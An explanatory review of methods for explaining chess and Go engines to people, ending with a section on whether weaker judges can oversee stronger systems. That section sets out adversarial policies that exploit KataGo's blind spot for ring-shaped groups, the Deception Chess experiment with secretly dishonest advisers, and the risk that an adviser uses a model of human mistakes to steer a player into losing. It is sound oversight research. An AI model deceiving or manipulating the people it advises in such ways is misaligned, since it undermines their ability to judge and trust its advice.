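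But weak calculation explains the mistakes in the first phase better than the improvement in the third. An hour with AlphaZero's solutions can't have made a grandmaster much better at calculating. The players may instead have learned which lines are worth calculating. Someone who has just seen several long-term sacrifices is more likely to calculate one move further when a line seems to lose the queen. This would be useful knowledge that people could apply in new positions, but it is a general habit, closer to priming than to learning 13 separate concepts.

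The players' notes could help show whether they already had the concept. A player who considered 9.Bg5 but rejected it because of a miscalculation already had the idea, while one who never considered it may have lacked the concept. The researchers collected written summaries from all three phases, but they can't publish individual answers for privacy reasons.

An experiment could also directly separate finding candidate moves from calculating them. Players would list the moves they wanted to consider, and an engine would then calculate the lines for them. Poor calculation could not explain a wrong choice after that, and players who now chose the right move would have needed only the calculation. If AlphaZero's move appeared on their lists more often after the lesson, that would show they had learned which moves to consider.

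### What a decisive repeat would need

Most of the competing explanations predict different results, so a better trial could test them against each other without a separate group of players for each. Every player would study some concepts and then solve three kinds of new puzzles.

| Cause of the improvement | Studied concepts | Other AlphaZero concepts | Positions where the natural move is best |
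|---|---|---|---|
| The particular concepts | Better | Little change | Little change |
| Expecting odd moves | Better | Better | Worse |
| General practice | Better | Better | Same or better |

The student network also improved on random positions after training on one concept, so players who learn a concept may get better at other puzzles too, which would make these predictions less clear-cut. The trial would therefore still need a second group that spends the same time on random AlphaZero positions of similar difficulty. Several players should study each concept, and half of them should get the two sets of puzzles in reverse order, so that an easier second set isn't mistaken for learning.

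A trial with a comparison group would also need more players. Suppose the comparison group improved from 25% to 35%, while the group that studied concepts again reached 47%. The trial would need about 260 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 35% and 47%. At 12 to 16 puzzles per player in the final phase, that is 16 to 22 players in each group, or more if one player's answers tend to be right or wrong together. There are enough grandmasters for a trial of this size, but it could not be limited to world champions.

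To avoid rewarding mere agreement with AlphaZero, the researchers could use a different strong engine to score each move by how much it reduces the player's winning chances, as the studies of Go professionals did. Players would then lose no points for choosing another move that is as good as AlphaZero's. Before the trial, the researchers could also discard positions where several moves are about equally good.

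A second test some weeks later would show whether the lessons last. Tournament results are too noisy for this. If half of a player's games are draws, detecting a gain of 10 Elo points would take roughly 5,000 games. Playing out games from positions where a concept applies would be far more practical.

The players could also write down each idea after the second phase. Other players could then try to use these descriptions on new puzzles, which would show whether people can pass the knowledge to each other without AlphaZero. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* scores explanations automatically by how well their ideas generalise to new positions, and the same approach might work for descriptions that people write.

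Schut and colleagues also suggest giving players as much time as they want and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero, so that they can see from its replies why it didn't choose those moves. Go professionals improved after they gained this kind of access to engines, so it may well make the lessons more effective. It would also make the results harder to interpret, because players who can try any move against the engine may learn many things unrelated to the concept.

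Other researchers could repeat the teaching part without DeepMind's help. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, but the study's supporting information includes all the positions the grandmasters saw. To repeat the whole study, they could look for new concepts in Leela, since *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* has reproduced the earlier search for human concepts with open-source networks. In Go, they could use KataGo.

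Nobody appears to have published such a repeat in either game. Later work has mostly built on the study's methods or cited its conclusion. Lomasov and colleagues call it the research most relevant to their own, but they looked for known human concepts and didn't teach anyone. Lin and colleagues cite it for identifying machine-specific concepts "transferable to humans", although the evidence for that transfer is still 11 additional puzzles solved by four people.

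## Explaining single moves in highlights, words and short programs

The four grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves and continuations but had to work out the reasons for themselves. Other researchers have tried to explain each move by highlighting the pieces that matter, putting the idea into words or writing it as a short program. Most players can follow these explanations immediately, unlike a trace of a network's sparse features, so researchers can easily test them on people. However, players can also easily believe an explanation that is wrong.

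### Highlighting the pieces that matter

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect a program's output. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) presented SARFA, a method that makes such maps for board games and video games. SARFA needs only the engine's scores for the available moves, so it works on Stockfish as well as on neural networks. In chess, it removes one piece at a time and compares the scores before and after.

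In one example, White moves a bishop to b6, which traps a black rook and the black queen. The move works only because a white knight protects the bishop. Removing the knight makes this one move much worse, so the map should highlight the knight. Removing White's queen makes every move worse, so the queen has no special connection with the bishop move. Removing a black pawn on c6 leaves the bishop move as good as before but improves a different move. Earlier methods also highlighted the queen and the pawn.

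To tell these cases apart, SARFA first turns the scores Q into shares, where â is the move to explain:

P(â) = e^Q(â) / Σ e^Q(a)

It then combines two quantities for each piece:

saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1 / (1 + D)

Δp is the fall in P(â) when the piece is removed. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how much the shares of the other moves change relative to each other. Suppose removing a piece lowers P(â) from 0.8 to 0.2, so Δp is 0.6. If the other moves keep their relative shares, D is 0 and the saliency is 0.75. If D is 1, the saliency drops to 0.55, because removing the piece also changes the relative shares of the other moves.

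The researchers gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with either no map or a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

The article describes the maps in the last row as slightly better than no map, which contradicts its own table. The maps in the third row made players worse, apparently because they highlighted pieces that had nothing to do with the tactic.

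SARFA's maps clearly helped, but each map explains only one move. Here that move was presumably the puzzle's solution, so the map would have pointed players towards the answer. The experiment measured how much such a hint helped, but didn't test whether players solved later puzzles better without maps.

SARFA also misses things that players care about. It can't highlight an empty square or an open file, because there is nothing to remove. If two pieces guard the same square, removing either one changes little, so both may look unimportant. Even a good map doesn't show how the pieces work together. In another example, Stockfish sacrifices its queen on h7 and the map highlights a rook and a bishop. The player still has to work out that the king must take the queen, that the rook then gives mate on h5, and that the bishop covers the escape square.

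### Patterns of stones in Go

Single pieces are even less informative in Go, where a stone's value depends on the shape it forms with others. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, therefore looked for groups of stones that affect KataGo's value network jointly. They measured White's advantage v as the log odds of a white win. For two stones, the interaction is

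I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

Suppose v is 0 with neither stone on the board, 0.2 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 1.5 with both. The interaction is then 1.0, which is how much more the pair is worth than the two stones separately. Interactions for larger groups are calculated the same way, alternately adding and subtracting the values of the smaller groups inside them by size. The researchers also included "or" interactions, which take effect if at least one of the stones is present.

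The number of combinations doubles with each stone, so the researchers chose five white and five black stones per position and left the others in place, which gives 1,024 versions of the board. The interactions reproduce the network's output on all of these versions by construction, and would do so for an untrained network too. The more interesting finding is that over 90% of the interactions had only small effects, though some of that simplicity comes from the procedure, which looks for the division into "and" and "or" that keeps the interactions small.

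Even so, explaining a single position took 100 to 250 interactions, which Zhou and colleagues considered too many to teach. They looked for combinations of stones that recurred in many interactions and, with guidance from professionals, picked out 50. Each combination receives a share of the effect of every interaction that contains it. For example, a three-stone combination receives three fifths of the effect of a five-stone interaction.

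Go players could make sense of many of the results. In one game, two overlapping three-stone shapes were each worth more to White than the four-stone shape that combined them. The players explained that once one of the shapes is there, the extra stone is a wasted move. But they were confused by two other groups of three stones in the same game, which had two stones in common. One group scored +1.00 for White and the other scored −1.15. On the log-odds scale, the first score would raise an even chance to 73%, and the second would lower it to 24%.

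The researchers present such conflicts as new insights into Go, but nobody has shown that they are. To compute the interactions, they had to evaluate boards with arbitrary stones missing, often with far more of one colour than the other. Such boards are rare in KataGo's training, and its estimates for them can be strange. A useful next step would have been to build normal positions with and without the puzzling shape and let KataGo play them out. The Go players also co-authored the study, and the article reports no test of whether anyone played better after seeing the patterns.

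### Why fluent commentary can be false

Language models can write chess commentary in the style of a coach, but they often lose track of the board. One remedy is to give them information from an engine. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) argues that an engine's raw search is too hard for a language model to interpret, and instead gives the model concepts found in a chess network. This is the system that explained Karpov's knight move to the centre by saying that the knight was in the centre, which only restates the move. A probe can supply the term "king safety", but the language model has to fill in what is wrong with the king's position, and it may make up the details.

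Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, measured how often such inventions occur. They split each commentary into small claims and had a language model check them with chess software that lists attacks, legal moves and engine scores. According to one commentary, a queen move to e4 put the queen in the centre, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared to enter along the e-file. The queen was in the centre, but it didn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file. Commentators often write all three things about queen moves, so the sentence sounds right to anyone who doesn't look at the board.

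The researchers tested models on 325 positions, each with a move to explain. For 125 of these, they also had a list of the ideas expert annotators mentioned.

| Model | False claims, no tools | False claims, with tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
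| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

"Tools" means that the model could use Stockfish and the other software before writing. Newer models have appeared since, but for every model tested, tools removed many of the factual errors. Even the best commentary still left out about two fifths of the experts' ideas, and GPT-5.4 became much more accurate without covering any more of those ideas. A commentary that takes a different but sound approach gets no credit on this measure, so the true coverage is probably somewhat higher.

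Without tools, the models could barely tell good moves from bad ones. Of the 265 moves, 41 were mistakes. GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but its published score implies that only five of those were mistakes, slightly fewer than the six or so expected if it had picked 39 at random. With tools, it caught all 41 mistakes, which mainly shows that it can read Stockfish's score.

A second language model can't be relied on to notice the errors. Hebbar and colleagues found 264 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable claims were false. The automatic judge from *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* had engine analysis to consult, but it still rated 40% of them at least four out of five for relevance. Hebbar and colleagues' own checker, which uses chess software, missed 21% of the 29 claims that four experienced players all confidently called wrong. Without the software, it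 missed 48%. The error rates in the table are therefore probably too low.

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to the internal layers of a Leela network. They first trained the connection on questions such as which pieces can give check. The model then improved over seven rounds of training. In each round, it analysed the positions after its most promising moves, combined these analyses into an explanation of the original position, and learned to produce that explanation without the extra analysis. Its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, near that of a typical grandmaster in online blitz. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated rating was 2071.

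Bhaskar and colleagues used playing strength as a proxy for the accuracy of the model's recommendations, tested whether it could justify them with tactical puzzles, and had language models rate the prose. Playing strength matters because a bad move can't have a good justification, but the model can still give a false reason for a strong move. Its connection to Leela's layers doesn't guarantee that the text describes Leela's computation, since the training rewarded good explanations of chess positions and the first examples came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

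### Written plans tested on students

An explanation can also serve as instructions. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had a language model write short plans based on Stockfish's best moves and its answers to several possible replies. They tested the plans on 30 university students with 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution in view, and ten with a plan written by the model o3.

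The score is the student's chance of winning from the final position, estimated from Stockfish's evaluation. The researchers calculated it once with the opponent playing the engine's top reply, and once with the opponent choosing whichever of three strong replies the student handled worst.

| Text shown | Top reply only | Worst of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Solution from the book | 0.573 | 0.531 |
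| Plan by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of text helped. The differences between them were small compared with the variation in individual students' scores, so they are hard to interpret. One plan called for taking a pawn on d5, but the piece there was a knight. The move was still correct, so a student who trusted the plan would have played well for a false reason.

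The text stayed on the screen the whole time, so the students may have followed the plan to the right moves without learning anything they could use afterwards.

More general advice was less useful for solving the puzzle at hand. In a related test, Cui and colleagues had o3 solve puzzles itself. It scored 0.622 without help, 0.611 with a list of relevant concepts, such as "fork", and 0.813 with a written plan. The concepts helped a weaker model more, raising its score from 0.195 to 0.320, but a plan raised it to 0.580. However, a player needs the general idea to reuse a lesson elsewhere, and the plan may not contain it.

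### Motifs written as programs

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Ori Press and Alexander Golubev test whether the idea in an explanation carries over to new positions. They start from two moves in the same position, one that keeps a modest advantage and one that loses it. They then look for a motif, a feature that appears in the continuations of the better move but not in those of the weaker one. The motif has to be a short Python function that returns True or False for a position, so a computer can check it on as many positions as necessary.

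To build the test for one pair of moves, Stockfish plays on after each of them for at least six half-moves, until the position is quiet, with no check or immediate win of material. It then branches into further plausible continuations. This produces three groups of positions:

- 12 positives, which follow the better move and keep its advantage.
- 12 negatives, which follow the weaker move.
- 8 nearby negatives, which follow the better move but contain a later mistake that loses the advantage.

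The language model sees four positives and four negatives. The remaining 24 positions, eight from each group, determine the score:

generalisation = the lowest of (share of positives that return True, share of negatives that return False, share of nearby negatives that return False)

The nearby negatives catch motifs that only indicate which move was played. In one example, the better move captures a pawn on d4 and the alternative captures on b5 with the queen. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true in the positive position and false in the negatives, but it is also true in a nearby negative, where the advantage has gone. The pawn is a by-product of the line, and a player who took it for the reason would draw the wrong lesson. If all eight nearby negatives had the pawn on d6, the motif would get 100% on positives, 100% on negatives and 0% on nearby negatives, and its score would be zero.

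Press and Golubev call such motifs brittle. Language models often produce them when simply prompted for an explanation. For one position, Opus 5 proposed the motif "each side has a queen and at least one rook", which was also true of every nearby negative.

Their method, BinProp, collects general motifs before it explains any particular move. It uses 200,000 positions from strong online games, half of them clearly better for the player to move and half clearly worse. It repeats four steps 100 times:

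1. A language model proposes a motif f as a Python function.
2. The program computes the separation score Δ(f), which is the share of winning positions where f is true minus the share of losing positions where it is true. It rejects f unless Δ(f) is above one percentage point.
3. It checks for overlap. If an existing motif already holds in more than 70% of the winning positions where f holds, it rejects f, unless f has the higher separation score and can replace the older motif.
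4. The language model sees the result, including positions where the motif failed, and tries again.

For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones, so its separation score is 56 points. A later proposal about having extra pieces was true in 10,870 winning positions, and the player was also ahead in material in all of them, so the overlap was 100%. The proposal's separation score was only 9.7 points, and BinProp rejected it.

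To explain a move, BinProp calculates each motif's fit, the lower of its accuracies on the four positives and the four negatives. It ranks the motifs by Δ(f) × fit and returns the top three. A language model then turns these three into text, while a script checks facts such as where the pieces stand.

### How well the motifs generalise

The researchers ran eight language models on 100 positions from master games, with and without BinProp.

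| Model | Direct prompting | BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 |
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 |
| Average | 0.079 | 0.235 |

BinProp nearly tripled the average score and raised Fable 5's from 3.1% to 29.6%. The improvement is well outside the margin of error for every model except DeepSeek V4 Pro. BinProp also raised all eight models' scores in Go and shogi, and seven models' scores in draughts.

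The scores are still low. A function that answered at random would get about half of each group of eight positions right, and the lowest of its three group scores would average about 0.35. No model reached 0.35 in chess. Real motifs can do worse than chance because the positions in a test resemble each other, and a motif that gives the same answer for all of them scores zero. BinProp avoids many bad explanations, but the motifs it picks usually fail on at least one of the three groups.

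It is also unclear which parts of the method matter. In shorter runs with four models, three did better when they proposed motifs independently, without feedback. Choosing at random among the motifs that fitted the eight example positions worked about as well as BinProp's ranking. But the check against the examples was essential, since dropping it and ranking by separation alone lowered Qwen3.5's result from 17.8% to 1.6%.

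Press and Golubev tested whether motifs that generalise contain useful chess knowledge. They drew random sets of ten motifs and built a simple evaluator from each set, which adds up a learned weight for each motif that holds. Evaluators built from sets with higher generalisation scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better (a rank correlation of 0.66). This is encouraging but not independent evidence, because the generalisation score also depends on separating lines that Stockfish rates higher from other lines.

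Most of the 192 motifs contain familiar ideas, such as extra material, the bishop pair or a safer king. A few are odd, such as GLM-5.2's proposal to count only the material on the central squares between c3 and f6. Many are too complicated for a person to use. For example, one of Fable 5's motifs can apply when material is level, provided that the player is not in check, has no piece in danger and has at least two of eight further advantages. The people who learned machine-written rules for the Island Game could handle only about two to four clauses. Python is explicit enough to satisfy Michie's demand for symbols, but a function can be readable line by line and still be too complicated to use during a game.

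The researchers also compared BinProp with plans of the kind that helped the students. The plans were converted into Python and scored 2.4%, slightly below direct prompting. The conversion may have lowered their score, but a plan is mostly about what to play in one position, so it had little that could generalise.

### What fifteen titled players preferred

Fifteen titled players took a survey. Most were FIDE Masters, three were International Masters, and none were grandmasters. Each question showed two positions and two explanations of why one position was better. The same language model wrote both explanations, one with BinProp and one without, and the players chose the better explanation without knowing which was which.

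The players picked BinProp's explanation in 59.9% of the 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9%. The interval includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference. When two players judged the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time.

On questions where all the players agreed, they chose BinProp 74.6% of the time, but the interval was even wider (48.4% to 94.7%). Selecting questions by agreement also tends to exaggerate any preference, because it leaves out those where players disagreed.

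The survey measured which explanations players preferred, not whether they learned from them. The players never had to use the explanations, and strong players may prefer one because it confirms what they already see in the position.

### True of the position, true of the engine

An explanation that is true of the position makes correct statements about chess, which anyone can check against the board or by playing out the lines, without knowing how the engine works. BinProp aims for this kind of explanation, and Press and Golubev state that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. They also applied BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37, a shoulder hit, by comparing it with alternatives from KataGo. They found three motifs that held after move 37 but not after the alternatives. These may be good reasons to play the move, but the analysis didn't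 use AlphaGo.

An explanation that is true of the engine identifies what led it to its choice. Saliency maps and stone interactions partly do this by measuring how the engine's output changes when a piece is removed. But they treat the engine as a black box, so they can't show whether its network recognised a pattern or its search calculated the same result.

An explanation can be true of the engine's reasoning but false about the position, which is clearest when the engine is wrong. Leela's network sometimes rejects a winning sacrifice in favor of a quiet move because it gives too much weight to the opponent's threats. "The threats were too dangerous" would then accurately explain the choice but misdescribe the position. A commentary system that looks only for good chess reasons would try to find something to praise in the quiet move and hide the mistake from anyone relying on the system.

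A player may learn nothing from an explanation, even a true one. "The queen moved to the centre" correctly describes the position, and it may even reflect how the engine chose the move, but it won't help anyone find the next one. To show that a player has learned from an explanation, researchers have to test the player again without it.

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, did so with a much simpler system. They used a version of Stockfish that still had its handwritten evaluation. Their program scaled the evaluation's terms to make them comparable, picked those with the most weight for a given move, and put them into ready-made sentences. A second version added facts that a chess expert thought players should know, such as checkmate, which the evaluation had no term for.

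Over several days, players practised endgames with no more than 12 pieces. Those given the sentences with the added expert knowledge chose significantly better moves than players in either of two comparison groups that received no explanations. Das and Chernova report that the improvement held after the sentences were removed, which meets the standard of transfer.

The sentences were only partly true of the engine, because they described how Stockfish scored positions and left out what its search found. They still taught the players, because people had written the evaluation's terms to capture what strong players know about chess. The players were therefore learning human knowledge that Stockfish stored in readable form.

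## Whether such lessons help a weaker judge catch a stronger system's errors

Das and Chernova's players chose better moves after their lessons, but an overseer has to judge whether a move the system has already chosen is good. He may be able to do this without playing nearly as well as the system. A beginner who would never find a mate in three can still confirm one by trying every defence, provided the engine shows him White's answer to each.

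Most decisions don't come with such a proof. When AlphaZero retreats a queen to improve its position over the next 20 moves, nobody can try every defence. The overseer has to rely on judgement, and a lesson that helps him play better may not improve that judgement.

### Playing better and judging better

Many chess students learn a standard sacrifice against a castled king. White's bishop takes the pawn on h7 with check, the king takes the bishop, a knight gives check from g5, and the queen comes to h5, threatening mate on h7. A student who knows this pattern wins games he would otherwise have drawn. But the sacrifice usually fails if Black can guard h7 in time, for example by bringing a bishop to f5.

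Suppose an engine plays the sacrifice in a position where it has overlooked such a defence. Before his lesson, the move would have baffled the student, and he might have asked for a second opinion. Now he recognises the pattern and approves. He has become a stronger player, but checking this move still takes calculation beyond his ability.

Some arithmetic shows how playing strength and judgement can come apart. Let p be the share of the engine's moves that are errors, h the share of errors that the judge questions, and f the share of good moves that he questions. The share of his objections that are correct is

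ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 10 of an engine's 1,000 moves are errors. A player who questions 60% of the errors and 30% of the good moves objects 303 times and is right 6 times, or 2% of the time. After studying, he prefers the engine's moves far more often and questions only 20% of the errors and 10% of the good moves. Most tests would show great progress. But he now catches 2 errors instead of 6, and still only 2% of his objections are correct. To judge better, he has to raise the share of errors he questions relative to the share of good moves he questions, which means learning where the engine goes wrong.

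### KataGo's blind spot

The best example of such knowledge comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. The adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against themselves, and used its network to predict its replies.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. To block this, the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and then trained a new adversary.

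This adversary found a flaw in how KataGo judges positions. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, which the researchers call a cyclic group, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and the capture decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, and it often corrects this estimate only one move before the capture, so anyone who relied on it would have had no useful warning.

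Giving KataGo more search lowers the adversary's win rate, but the adversary still wins most games. Go researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of simulated continuations per move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

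The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. But in these games its estimates of who would win were less confident than KataGo's and changed more gradually. A very weak player can apparently judge one kind of position better than a superhuman one, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to oversee a stronger system.

People could learn the plan too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's game records and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine stones. A professional with a nine-stone advantage would beat almost any opponent. By contrast, KataGo gave Shin Jin-seo two stones in the series he won.

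The plan also worked against other engines. Pelrine used it to beat Leela Zero, and other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. If an overseer had checked KataGo's evaluation against a second engine's, both might have been wrong in the same way.

### Three attempts to fix it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon lost almost every game, but after further training against the improved KataGo, it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

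Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to beat it. The other was a different type of network. KataGo's network combines information from neighbouring points, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it learned a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large groups. The researchers therefore built an engine around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

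| Engine | Attack | Visits by the engine | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | New ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, further attacks added | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
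| KataGo after nine rounds | Final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | New ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, one new adversary did well against shallow search but almost never won against deeper search. The vision transformer result is weaker evidence about superhuman play, because the researchers estimate that the model reaches only the level of top humans, and only with a great deal of search. Every defended engine still lost to some version of the ring, and a human expert could carry out several of the attacks by hand.

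The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and nobody seems to have published a test of a later one. Current versions may be much safer, or safe only against attacks like those in their training data.

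Tseng and colleagues point out that people can barely tell the rings apart and find them all about equally easy to defend against. Someone who understands one ring can handle the next, but training KataGo on one kind didn't fully protect it against others. This is a good reason to teach people about a system's errors even if its developers are already trying to train those errors away.

### Why years of study missed the error

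KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to analyse their games, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these flaws before their own work. Players were mostly studying positions that arise when both sides try to play well, and the ring probably almost never occurs in them. They also treated KataGo's evaluations as correct, so a player who reached a position that KataGo misjudged would probably have concluded that the mistake was his own.

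The adversary's training rewarded only wins against KataGo, so it did not confine the adversary to good moves. This suggests that an overseer should not expect to discover a system's errors by studying its strengths. The overseer needs to search for failures directly, which can take a lot of computing. Training the ring adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

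Wang and colleagues used interpretability only after the search had produced examples. They compared KataGo's activations in a position with a ring and in a copy where changing one stone had broken the ring. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25 but differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training KataGo against the attack changed the same channels. These channels might provide a warning that a ring is in danger, but the researchers didn't build one. Without the adversary's games, they would not have known which positions to compare.

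A list of known errors is never complete. A player who has learned about rings has no reason to expect the gift attack. If a search finds no errors, the system may have none, or the search may have been too short.

### Choosing between advisers

Pelrine could confirm that he had found an error by winning the game, but many overseers have to decide whom to believe before they see the result. In 2023, members of LessWrong tried to imitate this situation with a game called Deception Chess. A weak player faces a computer opponent and gets advice from three stronger players. One adviser wants him to win, and the other two secretly want him to lose.

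In the first game, the player was rated very roughly 800 to 900, the advisers about 1500 to 1600 and the opponent perhaps 1200 to 1300. The player won, but at the end he thought it 70% likely that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one.

Trusting a dishonest adviser had even helped him. At move 21, the honest adviser suggested an active queen move that would have caused problems. A dishonest adviser argued against it, and the player chose a quieter queen move that turned out to be best. Nine moves later, the honest adviser proposed giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame, and everyone found this suspicious. The dishonest advisers had also given mostly good advice in the first half of the game to gain his trust. The result was a success, but the game is poor evidence that he could tell who was lying.

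The player in the second game was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900. He was sure that one was lying, but hadn't realised that two were. Short of time, he followed a dishonest suggestion to capture a rook, although the honest adviser insisted that it was a terrible mistake. White took his queen in reply, and he lost. The gap in skill was so large that the honest adviser had found it hard to explain concrete lines beyond a move or two, and had to rely on general principles, which a liar can cite just as easily.

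Two games can't establish how skill gaps affect trust. The player in the second game was also confused about chess notation, which some participants considered a flaw in the experiment and others a realistic difficulty. One proposed improvement is to test players on a single decision on which strong players agree but weak players don't. This would save time and stop the player from judging advisers by how their earlier suggestions turned out. Judging advisers that way may not be possible when one bad decision does irreversible damage.

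### Better results without better judgement

Even a completely honest adviser may leave the person he helps no better at judging moves. Stockfish's best move assumes that the player will follow it up well. A weaker player might do better with an objectively worse move that leads to an easier position. In a study from April 2026, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, compared two ways of choosing a single move for a player:

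Stockfish's advice: the move a with the highest V*(position after a)

Fitted advice: the move a with the highest Vᴴ(position after a)

V* is the expected result if play continues perfectly, and Vᴴ is the expected result if a person with the player's rating continues. The researchers estimated Vᴴ with a Leela network they had further trained on 256 million positions from online games. Suppose one move would give a perfect player 0.9 points on average but a club player only 0.5, and another would give the perfect player 0.75 and the club player 0.65. Stockfish recommends the first move, while the advice fitted to the club player is the second.

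They tested this with 20 players and 600 games. Each game started from the position after the chosen move, and the participant played on against a model that imitated people of similar strength. Below a rating of 2000, participants did significantly better after the fitted move than after Stockfish's, by over 35 percentage points in the weakest group. Above 2000, the two kinds of advice worked about equally well.

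These large differences come from positions the researchers selected because their model predicted a gap of at least 20 points. In simulations from randomly chosen positions, the fitted advice was better by just over 2 points at a rating of 800 and about 0.3 points at 2400.

The participants never saw the alternatives or an explanation, and they didn't decide whether to accept the move, so their results improved without their needing to understand the advice. Advice fitted to a player may still be useful for oversight, because it keeps the game in positions the player can handle. But the same model of human mistakes could also be used to pick a move that looks sound and leads that player to lose. Past good results would not show when an adviser had started using it that way.

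### Weak teachers and strong students

A weaker judge may also shape a stronger system by training it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with language models in place of people. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it answer new questions. Then they trained a much larger model on the small model's answers, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers, which gave an estimate of the best it could do. Their measure is

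performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the student 35% and the comparison model 50%, the student has recovered half the gap.

One of the tasks was to find the first move of a chess puzzle. Students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes recovered over 40% with supervisors closer to their own size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap, whereas on language tasks they recovered more. The results improved when the researchers used a chain of intermediate-sized models, each teaching the next.

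Later work made better use of weak teachers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a teacher's activations whether the teacher's answer was correct. They trained the student only on the answers that the network rated most likely to be correct. One teacher solved 6.9% of the chess puzzles in the test, but about 95% of the selected answers were correct. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that each student solved after training on the same number of puzzles.

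| Teacher (own score) | Student | Random answers from the teacher | Filtered answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-7B | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The largest Qwen3 student did better with filtered answers than with correct ones, which was possible because the two sets contained different puzzles. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The filtered puzzles tended to be easier, but that can't be the whole reason, since the student scored only 35.9% with an unfiltered set that had the same mix of difficulty.

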